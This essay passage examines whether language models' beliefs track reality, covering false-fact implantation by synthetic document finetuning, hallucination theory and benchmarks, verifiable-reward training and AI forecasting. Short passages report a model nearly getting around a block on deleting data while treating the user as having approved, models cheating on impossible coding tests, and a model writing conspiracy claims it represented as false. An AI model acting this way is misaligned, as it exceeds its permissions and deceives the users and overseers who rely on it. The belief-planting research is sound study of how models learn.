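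Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic equations such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, with three operations on whole numbers below 100. There are about six billion ways to write the left-hand side, so nobody has ever written most of them down, and there is no consensus about them for a model to learn. A probe can separate the correct equations from the incorrect ones only if the model does some of the calculation. They found a truth direction for arithmetic, but it appeared in later layers than for simple facts, and probes transferred much less well once checking a statement took several steps. This is some evidence that models represent more than what they have read, at least where computation can settle the answer. For claims about the world, experimenters can make the training text disagree with the truth by planting falsehoods in it.

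## What does a model believe when its sources are wrong?

Researchers can test what a model's beliefs depend on by changing the reports while the world stays the same. Suppose they train a model on thousands of documents stating that bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes. Bakers still use about 350°F, so if the model comes to believe the higher figure, its belief follows the documents rather than what bakers do. The model's original belief may still have tracked what bakers do, because recipes would have changed if bakers had switched to 450°F. But the experiment shows whether anything besides the reports keeps the belief accurate.

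### Planting false facts

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents as if they were extra pretraining text.

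The model came to accept most of the false claims, such as that twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to instill. After training on documents about a law of gravity that weakens with the cube of distance, the model used this inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the correct inverse-square law. The inverse-cube law therefore doesn't count as a belief as defined here, because it guided the model's output only in some contexts.

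Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim and mixed in as many ordinary web pages. The claims were of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
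| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers then tested how deeply the model held each claim. They asked the model with the false belief about cakes to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. They told the model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. A second model argued against the claim for four turns. Apart from the egregious ones, most planted claims survived these tests, and the model often defended them with details from the documents. It also gave the planted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. When the researchers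 put the false claim only in the prompt, the model also used it but often abandoned it when challenged.

Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons step by step, held its planted beliefs about as firmly after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. Larger models accepted planted claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

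Standard truth probes classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of the planted events dated after the model's original training text and three of the five dated earlier. So for plausible claims, a truth direction can match the text rather than the world when the two disagree.

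The probability the original model gave a false claim accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how strongly the trained model believed it. Whether the training documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognise the notice when asked, but the notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims. Training the model on conversations in which it was told to *pretend* the claims were true did prevent belief.

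These experiments are harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because the documents all agree and the model is trained on them last. A person who read 40,000 articles recommending a hot oven would probably use one too. But belief usually appeared after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, whereas pretraining uses trillions.

The model resists egregious claims because they conflict with a large body of earlier reports that fit together. Its training text includes a great deal about tides, satellites and orbits, and planets could not keep stable orbits if gravity followed an inverse cube law. The model has made no physical observations of its own, so its resistance is not evidence of direct contact with reality.

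Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked part of its prompt. They tested it with simple questions about claims that were not in its training. The original model gave the false answer as its own knowledge 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 other claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. It was still hard to make the model accept egregious claims, and it abandoned false claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim did.

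The single-claim models instead became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a similar side effect in a 3-billion-parameter model, where a planted falsehood changed unrelated beliefs as well as related ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always change to fit the falsehood.

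### Common misconceptions

Training text contains many false claims because people believe them and write them down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected if the errors come from the training text, since larger models imitate that text more closely.

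A false answer didn't necessarily show a false belief, because a model that predicts how a web page will continue may predict a myth even if it also stores the correction. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models on objectives other than predicting text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger, and post-training has since become standard. Their test is no longer a good measure of whether models can recognize a misconception, because its questions and correct answers have been online for five years.

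### Models trained only on old text

Old text makes a cleaner test because its writers could not have known about later corrections. According to daily.dev, the History LLMs project at the University of Zurich has trained 4-billion-parameter models on text that ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens, along with a test about 2,344 events to check what the model knows and whether later knowledge has leaked in. Another model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931.

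The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These are bad forecasts, not mistakes that its sources made about their own time. A better test would use a mistake that experts of the period shared, as with the aether. From the 1920s until 1956, for example, textbooks gave the human chromosome count as 48 instead of 46, so a model that had learned the biology of 1946 should answer 48.

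Such models are also likely to inherit the moral beliefs of their period. A model trained on text from 1913 would learn the distance to the Moon and arguments for empire from the same newspapers. The Zurich team plans special access rules for sensitive historical content. But there is less evidence on moral beliefs than on factual ones, and Luo and colleagues' test covers only events.

The text available in 1913 also contains dissent on both moral and factual questions. Suffragists argued that women should vote, and Alfred Wegener argued that continents move. A model could represent both views, but training would reward it for giving them about as much weight as writers did at the time. Text can sometimes count against a moral view that rests on a factual claim. Some opponents of women's education said that women could not master advanced mathematics, but in 1890 newspapers reported that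 Philippa Fawcett had beaten every man in Cambridge's mathematics examinations. A model could detect that conflict, but it is a separate question whether moral beliefs are connected closely enough for such corrections to work more widely.

Limited ability could also explain why one of these models repeats an old error. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's base model was the best at judging which wording was authentic, but its chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The developers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*, gives some evidence that such models can go beyond their sources. After seeing a few examples in the prompt, models trained on text from before digital computers wrote some correct Python programs. They did far worse than models trained on web text but improved slowly with size.

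### Outplaying the players

Text can contain enough information to correct the mistakes of the people who wrote it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, giving them only the moves and results, not the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another only from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500.

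They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the model's most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, the software chooses moves in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model that has learned those probabilities perfectly then plays like a player drawn at random from the training data for each move. If R is the average quality of the moves and there are k players, then

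R(model) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k

This average can't be higher than the best player's score. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always chooses the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

Suppose that in one position players choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies will also choose the best move 40 per cent of the time. Near zero, it will choose the best move every time, because that move is the most common. But if the other 60 per cent of players all make the same bad move, the model will make it every time and play worse than the players do on average. Independent reports were better evidence than copied ones for the same reason, because their errors were less likely to coincide.

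A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outplay those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games. Where low temperature did help, most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which is what we would expect if it mainly prevented occasional blunders.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on small models trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47 per cent of pairs, about the same as guessing, and larger models showed no preference for the truth either. The figure was 79 per cent when the errors followed two different rules and 86 per cent when they followed five.

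The models had not become more confident in the truth overall. The correct answer still had slightly less than half of the combined probability of all the answers. It was usually more probable than any one of the others because the rest of the probability was split among the false answers.

### Learning which sources to trust

A majority vote among sources fails when most of them share an error, but a model could still do well if it learned to rely on the better ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and list it as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. The other two are cancelling out errors and generalising to new cases.

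*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models learn which sources to trust from ordinary training. The researchers gave famous people meaningless names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of these names and on questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the other tag always conflicted with the answers.

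The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, this time without questions or answers. It learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag, which it could have identified only from the earlier training. The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

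The effect also had a limit. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the source hardly matters, possibly because the tags were perfect guides to the answers, whereas a famous institution's name is a much weaker guide to whether a web page is accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they made the tags less reliable. In both studies, the model could judge sources only by whether they agreed with other text.

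### Which errors text can correct

A model can also learn facts that don't appear in any single document. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without being given the documents again or reasoning step by step. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

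The same connections between facts can reveal a mistake. Suppose one document puts the unnamed city 344 kilometres from London, which is right for Paris, and another puts it 200 kilometres from Berlin. London and Berlin are about 930 kilometres apart, so no city fits both, and distances to Madrid and Rome would show which figure is wrong. But if someone replaced every distance with the correct one for Brussels, the model would conclude that the city was Brussels, and nothing in the documents would contradict that.

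Training on text can therefore correct errors that people make independently, as long as the truth is still the most common answer. It can also correct a shared error that conflicts with enough other text, although a model may reject the error in one context and use it in another, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with gravity. It can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares and that conflicts with little other text.

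The human chromosome count was close to being such an error. Biologists had accepted the count of 48 that Theophilus Painter published in 1923, and very little else in print depended on whether the number was 48 or 46. A model trained on every biology book of 1946 would have had almost no evidence against 48. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the number to 46 in 1956 by counting chromosomes in clearer preparations of human cells.

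## What do hallucinations show?

A model that gave the human chromosome count as 48 would be repeating an error from its textbooks, but models also make errors that are in no textbook. In 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Each answer was a *hallucination*, a plausible, confident and false statement with no basis in the model's sources. Critics often cite hallucinations as evidence that language models' beliefs don't track the world. But an invented birthday doesn't match any human report either, so it is also a problem for the view that models simply inherit what people have written.

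### Why a model invents birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models would invent facts even if their training text contained no errors. They compare producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. The first task is at least as hard as the second, because we could use a model that produced only valid statements to judge a statement by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability.

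Suppose we test a model as a judge. Half of the test statements come from error-free text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. If there are E possible errors, we count the model as judging a statement valid when it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, δ is small if the statements above the threshold make up about the same share of the model's output as they do of the text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities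 of those statements up or down.

A calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones. A model could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", or by reciting true sentences from its training text, but then it would be bad at predicting new text.

Birthdays are a clear case because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. A new birthday statement is much like the one we removed, so about 20 per cent of new ones will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This way of estimating what is missing from a sample goes back to Alan Turing.

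If users ask about people as often as writers mention them, the model will lack the answer to about a fifth of their questions. Writers rarely publish the fact that they don't know someone's birthday, so a model that imitates them will usually give a date. One guess in 365 will be right, which leaves an error rate of

0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199

The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, but their number is evidence of how many others it has never seen. The exact theorem includes correction terms that make it useless for 1,000 statements. With 100 million statements, 20 per cent of them again about birthdays that appear only once, it implies that a perfectly calibrated model will almost certainly be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time.

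*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies an earlier version of the argument to posts about what somebody had for lunch. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But the argument doesn't cover every hallucination. Most academic papers appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. There is also no statistical reason for arithmetic errors, because a model can learn the rule.

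Miao and Kearns (2025) studied the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Its strength varied so much between models and datasets that they drew only qualitative conclusions, so the 20 per cent in the birthday example is best taken as a rough guide.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" more often than writers do. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines.

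They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the same guess has an expected score of −6.

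### Known and unknown names

To decline at the right times, a model must internally distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to find directions that mark whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering the model along these directions could make it refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it didn't. The directions came from the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned from predicting text.

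Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when this mechanism misfires, for example when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has stored no birthday for that person.

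A model can recognise a name without having true beliefs about what it refers to. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small Google model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic, and steering its entity recognition features works on this false answer too. The features seem to mark whether the model has an answer, right or wrong.

Calibration is further evidence that models represent their own uncertainty. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers it gave a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning made its calibration worse, although Kalai and Vempala note that post-training also reduced hallucination.

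A model that invents a fact may even represent it as made up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that translates activations into short phrases. When the model invented facts, the translations often described them as fabricated. But in another case, when the model was about to get around a block on deleting data, the translations suggested that it represented the user as having approved this, when the user had not. So a model may represent some of its inventions as false and others as true. This evidence is limited. Most of it comes from an early version of the model and from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, and the translations could be wrong.

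### How often current models invent facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions that they must answer without looking anything up. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, but its net score was 46.

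These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and about 5 per cent wrongly, while Fable answered about 22 per cent wrongly. Fable's hallucination rate was therefore about 69 per cent, even though it knew more of the answers. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks an answer and is a poor guide to how much it knows. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100 per cent.

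Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2 per cent a few hours later. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and checked both the references they gave and the content. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and in more than 30 per cent with it.

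Models have improved on the same kind of test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best net scores were only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. But models that know more don't always make up fewer answers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, because it declined to answer less often.

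### Three kinds of error

Inventing a fact differs from repeating a false report and from asserting something that the model represents as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives examples of the last. When instructed to produce conspiracy theories, the model wrote that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false but gave the low level of harm as the reason for complying.

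| Error | Example | Does it match a human report? | Does the model represent it as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a false report | Humans have 48 chromosomes | Yes | Usually |
| Inventing where reports are missing | Adam Kalai was born on 3 July | No | Often unclear |
| Asserting what it represents as false | The Moon landing was faked | Often | No |

The categories can overlap, since a model may invent a fact and represent it as invented. They also leave out miscalculations. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the question contained all the information it needed.

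Whether all of these errors count as hallucinations depends on what the model's output is compared with. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as an inaccurate model of a reference world, and asks researchers to specify which world they mean. Repeating the old chromosome count is accurate if the reference world is the training text, but an error if it is the actual world.

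The invented birthday fails by both standards. But it doesn't seem to express a belief, because a belief must guide the model's answers across contexts, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time. Such cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's actual beliefs track the world. If a model gave the same invented date every time and used it to work out Kalai's age, it would have a false belief that came from no human report, which would count against both tracking and faithful inheritance.

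Even an invented answer can depend partly on facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, but all three titles were about machine learning or algorithms, which is roughly his field. If he had been a botanist, the titles would probably have mentioned plants. What people had written about him influenced the subject of the invented titles, and the rest followed the usual style of dissertation titles.

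### Inventing a moral claim

A model trained on slaveholders' writings could repeat false moral reports, and a model could tell a user that a plan is fine while internally representing it as wrong. It is less clear what it would mean for a model to invent a moral claim. Some apparent cases are factual hallucinations, such as a made-up papal ruling on lotteries, which a historian could check against the archives.

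Suppose instead that a user asks whether it would be wrong to sell her place on the waiting list for an allotment, and nobody has written about this. The model answers yes, because it would be unfair to people who can't pay. This verdict matches no report, so it would be a hallucination if the reference world were the training text. But people also apply familiar principles to new cases, and we don't usually accuse them of making things up.

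Moral claims are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Most philosophers think that if selling a place on one list is wrong and selling a place on another is not, the two cases must differ in some other way. Two people's birthdays can differ without any such further difference. A model may therefore be able to work out a moral verdict from others it has learned, as it can with arithmetic. So the calculation for birthdays doesn't imply that a model must invent a fixed share of its moral claims.

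We would still need something to compare the allotment verdict with before we could call it a mistake. For factual claims, researchers can build a small world and specify everything in it, as *HalluWorld* (2026) does. Even the best model, OpenAI's o3, hallucinated 15.5 per cent of the time on the hardest grid-world cases. Nobody could specify a world's moral facts this way without assuming some moral view. If we compared the verdict with what most people think, we would be testing a belief about public opinion.

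A more promising test is whether the model gives a consistent verdict. If it condemns the sale in one conversation and approves of it in the next, with equally confident reasons and no relevant change in the facts, it is inventing its verdicts much as DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays. A model that gives the same verdict every time passes the test, but its consistency could come from a prejudice.

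## Do current systems meet the world other than through human reports?

The claim that language models only inherit human testimony applies best to pretraining on text. Current systems also take in images, run programs, search the web and operate laboratory equipment, and some of this input doesn't depend on what anyone believes. How far it can correct a model depends on what produces it and on whether it changes the model's weights or only its answer in a single conversation.

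### Cameras, searches, programs and laboratories

A photograph is a record, like an Othello move list. Light from a heron determines the pixels in its photograph, whatever the photographer thinks the bird is. A model trained on many such photographs can learn what herons look like, and this could correct a false description it has read. But people aim the cameras and write the captions. In many systems that accept images, training scores only the words the model produces about the picture. If most captions called herons cranes, the model would learn the wrong name even though the pixels were accurate. Readings from other working sensors, such as thermometers, can correct beliefs about what those sensors measure.

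Web search mostly returns more testimony, and its main advantage is that this testimony is newer. A model whose training text ended before a country moved its capital can find a news report of the move and answer correctly, although the belief stored in its weights stays the same. Search can also return twenty copies of one false story. Some tools return records instead of testimony, such as the latest reading from a weather station.

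When a model runs a program, it gets the result directly from the computer, without a human report. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a single line of code would have returned the right answer, 1. Running code can correct beliefs about calculations and about how software behaves, such as whether a command still exists in the latest version of a program.

Laboratory experiments can correct a much wider range of beliefs. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots in a system called Coscientist, which planned and carried out two well-known types of reaction. Chemical analysis showed that the expected products had formed, but it could have shown that they hadn't, even if that contradicted the textbooks. At one point the system used the wrong name for a heating command. The command's failure revealed the mistake, and the system then found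 the right name in the manual, which is a form of human testimony.

Experiments also partly answer Sutton's objection that training text doesn't respond to what a model does. But GPT-4's weights did not change, so the results could not give it lasting beliefs. Developers would have to train a model on such results, and laboratory experiments are slow, since a computer can test thousands of short programs in the time it takes to grow one dish of cells.

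### Training with a test that can fail

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses automatic checks to change a model's weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with training on human preferences, in which developers first build a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. With verifiable rewards, software checks the outcome itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version of the procedure for mathematics. For a coding task, such as writing a program that gives the number of days in February of any year, it works like this:

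1. The model writes several programs in response to the same request, say eight.
2. Software runs each program on a few test years, such as 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, and compares the results with the expected answers: 28, 29, 28 and 29.
3. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. Suppose six programs treat every fourth year as a leap year and so return 29 for 1900. The other two include the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and they pass.
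4. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct program has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58.

5. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct programs more likely and those of the incorrect ones less likely.

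Tests can score a model's programs during training without a human rater reading them. The computer runs each program and compares its output with an answer that a programmer supplied. The expected answer for February 1900 is 28 days because the programmer knew the leap-year rule. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an old error that Microsoft keeps for compatibility, so a programmer who copied the expected answers from Excel would train the model to make the same mistake. Other checks depend less on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program crashes or how long it takes to run.

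A model can also pass a test without solving the problem. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes coding tasks altered to be impossible, for example by requiring a program to run faster than any program could, so a model that passes must have cheated. Rewarding the model would teach it something true about the weaknesses of the tests, but nothing about how to do the task.

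Cai and colleagues describe another limit of the procedure. If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that writes a correct program once in a hundred attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. This kind of training therefore lets reality correct a model only on tasks the model already solves occasionally.

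### Does this training add knowledge?

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards teach a model anything new or only bring out what it learned in pretraining. They often measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 0.92. If training raises its pass@1 to 0.9, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@256 rises only to about 1. A large rise in pass@256 would be better evidence that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

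Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models do better than the models they started from on the first attempt, but worse when each has hundreds of attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the original model could sometimes solve. Solving problems that the original model had finished eight times and got wrong every time added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 per cent held up when Yang generated more answers or read the solutions.

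Other results favour the view that reinforcement learning can add to what a model can already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to models partway through pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL for the claim that unusually long training lets models solve some problems that the original model failed despite many attempts.

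In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do each step but rarely combines them, training may teach it the combination. Qu describes an experiment in which models learned two functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), a combination they had never seen. But in Qu's own tests on three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough to make the training effective.

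Cai and colleagues supplied such examples deliberately. In each round, they had a teacher write out solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, then continued training with verifiable rewards. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with verifiable rewards alone. The new abilities therefore depended partly on instruction, which is closer to testimony than to a test result.

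Even if training only brings out what a model has already learned, it can make the model less dependent on testimony. Suppose a model has learned both leap-year rules from human code and uses the wrong one 95 per cent of the time, because most programmers do. Training with the February test could reverse that proportion without teaching the model a new rule. Its choice would then depend on which programs pass the test rather than on which rule people write more often.

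This argument assumes that the gains come from the information in the rewards. Yang cites work in which spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is right, reproduced much of the usual improvement. In those cases the checks can't have corrected the model. To show that checks do correct a model, researchers need to compare rewards for right answers with spurious ones on the same problems.

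### Forecasting events nobody has reported

Forecasting is a good test of whether a model can do more than repeat what it has read. A model can't answer a question about next month's inflation rate by repeating a report of it, because no report exists yet. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that for this reason the answers to forecasting questions can't leak into a model's training data.

The best systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because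 it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

A more recent contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, among the remaining challenges.

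Forecasters can copy other people's forecasts, even though they can't copy a report of the outcome. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The benchmark supplies a recent market price with each of these, and the superforecasters had it too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and that none clearly did better after correction for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely more than the 50 they would have got by always answering "50 per cent". With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it.

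Software generates the other half of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, so there is no prediction market to copy. By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the benchmark's preliminary results. This is better evidence that AI systems can reach true beliefs about events that no human has reported or predicted for them, though they still rely on human reports and records. The top-ranked system on the main leaderboard, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information about each, and combines forecasts from several models.

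### Proving what no one had proved

New mathematical results are another test that a model can't pass by repeating answers it inherited from people. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by one of its internal Claude models. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, every complex linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space maps at least one line through the origin, called an invariant subspace, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. They wanted to know whether every transformation that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor must map a closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude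 constructed a transformation that maps no such subspace into itself.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the computer version of the proof through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit notes that two papers posted in 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, had claimed to prove the opposite. The model could not have inherited the right answer from people, and some of the most relevant human testimony was wrong.

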